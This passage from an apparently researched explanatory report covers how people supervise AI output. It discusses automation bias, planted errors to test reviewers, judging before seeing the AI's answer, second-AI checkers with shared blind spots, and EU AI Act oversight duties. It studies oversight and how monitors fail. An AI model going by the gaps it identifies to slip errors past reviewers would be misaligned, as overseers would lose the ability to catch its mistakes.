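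Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in AI agents' output and giving reviewers a rest, different work or retraining when they miss them. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results to judge staff performance. Planting errors also creates a safety risk, because a fault that a reviewer misses could end up in the finished product, and an agent could carry out a planted harmful action that someone approves.

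### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

They also propose that people record their own decision before seeing the AI's. This prevents the AI's answer from anchoring their first judgment. It also gives people practice at the task and leaves a record of their unaided performance, which an employer could use to notice deskilling without switching the AI off.

In the eye-tracking experiment, breast-screening readers found far fewer of the unmarked cancers when they worked with AI. This suggests that they could avoid most of the additional misses if they examined each case unaided first and kept their findings after seeing the AI's marks. But they might still abandon a correct finding when the AI hasn't marked anything there. A hospital could ask readers to give a reason whenever they withdraw a finding, which would at least show how often this happens.

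Forming a judgment before seeing the AI's answer takes extra time, and how much depends on the task. A radiologist has to look at a scan twice, first without the AI and then with it. For a program or a long report, forming an independent answer means doing most of the work, so there would be little point in using the AI. A reviewer could save time by only listing what the output should contain before reading it. For example, a lawyer who lists the clauses a contract needs can check the AI's draft against the list, and is more likely to notice if one is missing.

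People may not choose to work this way. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest letting users decide whether and when to see the AI's output, but someone in a hurry will probably look right away.

Judging first also can't give people knowledge they lack. A supervisor whose skill has already faded will often record a wrong answer, so she has good reason to defer to the AI when they disagree.

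### Aids that leave some of the reasoning to the user

Some aids require the user to help work out the answer. Gawron describes an experiment by Kerstholt and Passenier on ships' control systems. Students who had to enter values themselves took fewer incorrect actions than those with a fully automatic aid, and worked in a more structured way once they had no aid.

Entering the values made students look at the equipment and decide what was relevant, so the aid may have taught them a method and also kept them from becoming complacent. But people who take a more structured approach don't necessarily find more faults. The results on hints and guided tutoring fit the same idea, though they also concern learning rather than supervision.

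An AI agent could involve its user in a similar way by offering several possible actions to choose from, instead of asking her to approve one. This takes longer, and most users adopt agents to save time. It would also be a poor design where someone has to act within seconds. And if the agent proposes all the options, the user may never think of a better one.

Another experiment in the same study, with 39 maritime students, suggests that an aid's mistakes can keep people alert. False alarms made the students check the automated systems more often, but the students also took longer to solve problems, partly because they worked on them one at a time. Planting errors that the employer can identify and remove would therefore be better than deliberately making an aid less reliable.

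### Checking with a second AI system

The other measures all require more work from the supervisor, who may already have more output than she can read. A second AI system can check every output and point out possible errors, including ones that look like normal output. This should help with both inattention and lost skill, because confirming a reported bug is usually much easier than finding one.

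There is some evidence that design can help people find errors. AI-written critiques helped people find more flaws in the research Leike described, and traffic-light ratings of ChatGPT's recommendations improved doctors' scores. Mitchell and colleagues also support automated checks, at least for properties that don't require judgment. If a program can confirm that a file exists or that a total adds up, people have little reason to check it themselves. The best argument for automating more than this is that the realistic alternative is often no review. At the software company, about a third of changes had no human reviewer by the end of the study.

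The main objection is that the two systems may make the same mistakes. Developers may have trained them on similar data, or both may misread the same ambiguous instruction. A person who relies on the second system would then miss the errors that both of them miss. Whether she is better off depends on how many errors it flags and how carefully she checks the rest:

share caught = share flagged + (1 − share flagged) × share of the rest she finds herself

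This assumes that she acts on every correct flag. The table uses the breast-screening figures as an example, with a reviewer who catches 71% of the first system's errors when working alone. It compares the results if she stays equally careful with the results if she finds only 39% of the unflagged errors.

| Share of errors the second AI flags | Total caught if she finds 71% of the rest | Total caught if she finds 39% of the rest |
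|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94% | 88% |
| 52% | 86% | 71% |
| 30% | 80% | 57% |

A second AI helps a reviewer who stays as careful as she was without it. If she becomes as inattentive as the screening readers did, she catches more errors with it than alone only if it flags more than about half of them. In this example, she catches fewer errors with a checker that flags 30% of them than she would alone, even though all its flags are correct.

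A company should judge an AI checker by the share of the first system's own errors that it catches. If the two systems have the same blind spots, the checker might flag 80% of errors that researchers inserted into good work but only 30% of those the first system made itself. The company should therefore test the checker on mistakes that the first system made and that people found by other means. It should also have people review some outputs without the checker, or it will never learn about the errors that both systems miss.

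The supervisor still needs enough skill to judge the flags. Suppose the checker flags 16 of 20 wrong outputs and 5% of 980 correct ones. It would raise 65 flags, and about three-quarters of them would be false. A supervisor who couldn't tell the false flags from the real ones would either damage good work or start to ignore the flags.

### What laws and professional rules require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As Mitchell and colleagues summarize the law, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret outputs, and override or disregard them. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had moved the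 start of the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the system.

Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch or requires organizations to measure the share they do catch. A hospital could appoint a trained doctor and give her the power to override the AI without finding out how many of its mistakes she notices. Regulators could still ask for evidence, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. Gaube and colleagues define oversight as effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe, and a training certificate isn't evidence of that.

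In a 2013 advisory safety alert, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to promote flying by hand when appropriate, to keep up pilots' manual skill. Following this advice should make pilots better at taking over from the autopilot, but it doesn't test whether they notice when the autopilot is wrong.

The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has published a curriculum for the safe and effective use of AI. According to Pedersen and colleagues, it discusses algorithm aversion, or reluctance to use an algorithm's advice, and how doctors' existing beliefs affect their work with AI. A doctor can understand these biases and still miss polyps. To find out whether she does, a hospital would have to check recordings for polyps that neither she nor the software marked.

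Airport security comes closest to requiring a test of detection. Buser and colleagues report that the European Union prescribes extra training for screeners who score below a threshold on planted threats. The researchers recommend a more reliable measure than 100 images provide, because a low score has consequences for the screener. Reaching that reliability would have taken between 159 and 324 images per person, depending on the half-year. In the last half-year of the study, 82% of screeners hadn't seen enough images to reach it.

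The airport score also counts only hits, so a screener who stopped every bag would get a perfect score. The system didn't record false alarms in a usable form, partly because screeners also stop bags for ordinary violations such as large bottles of liquid.
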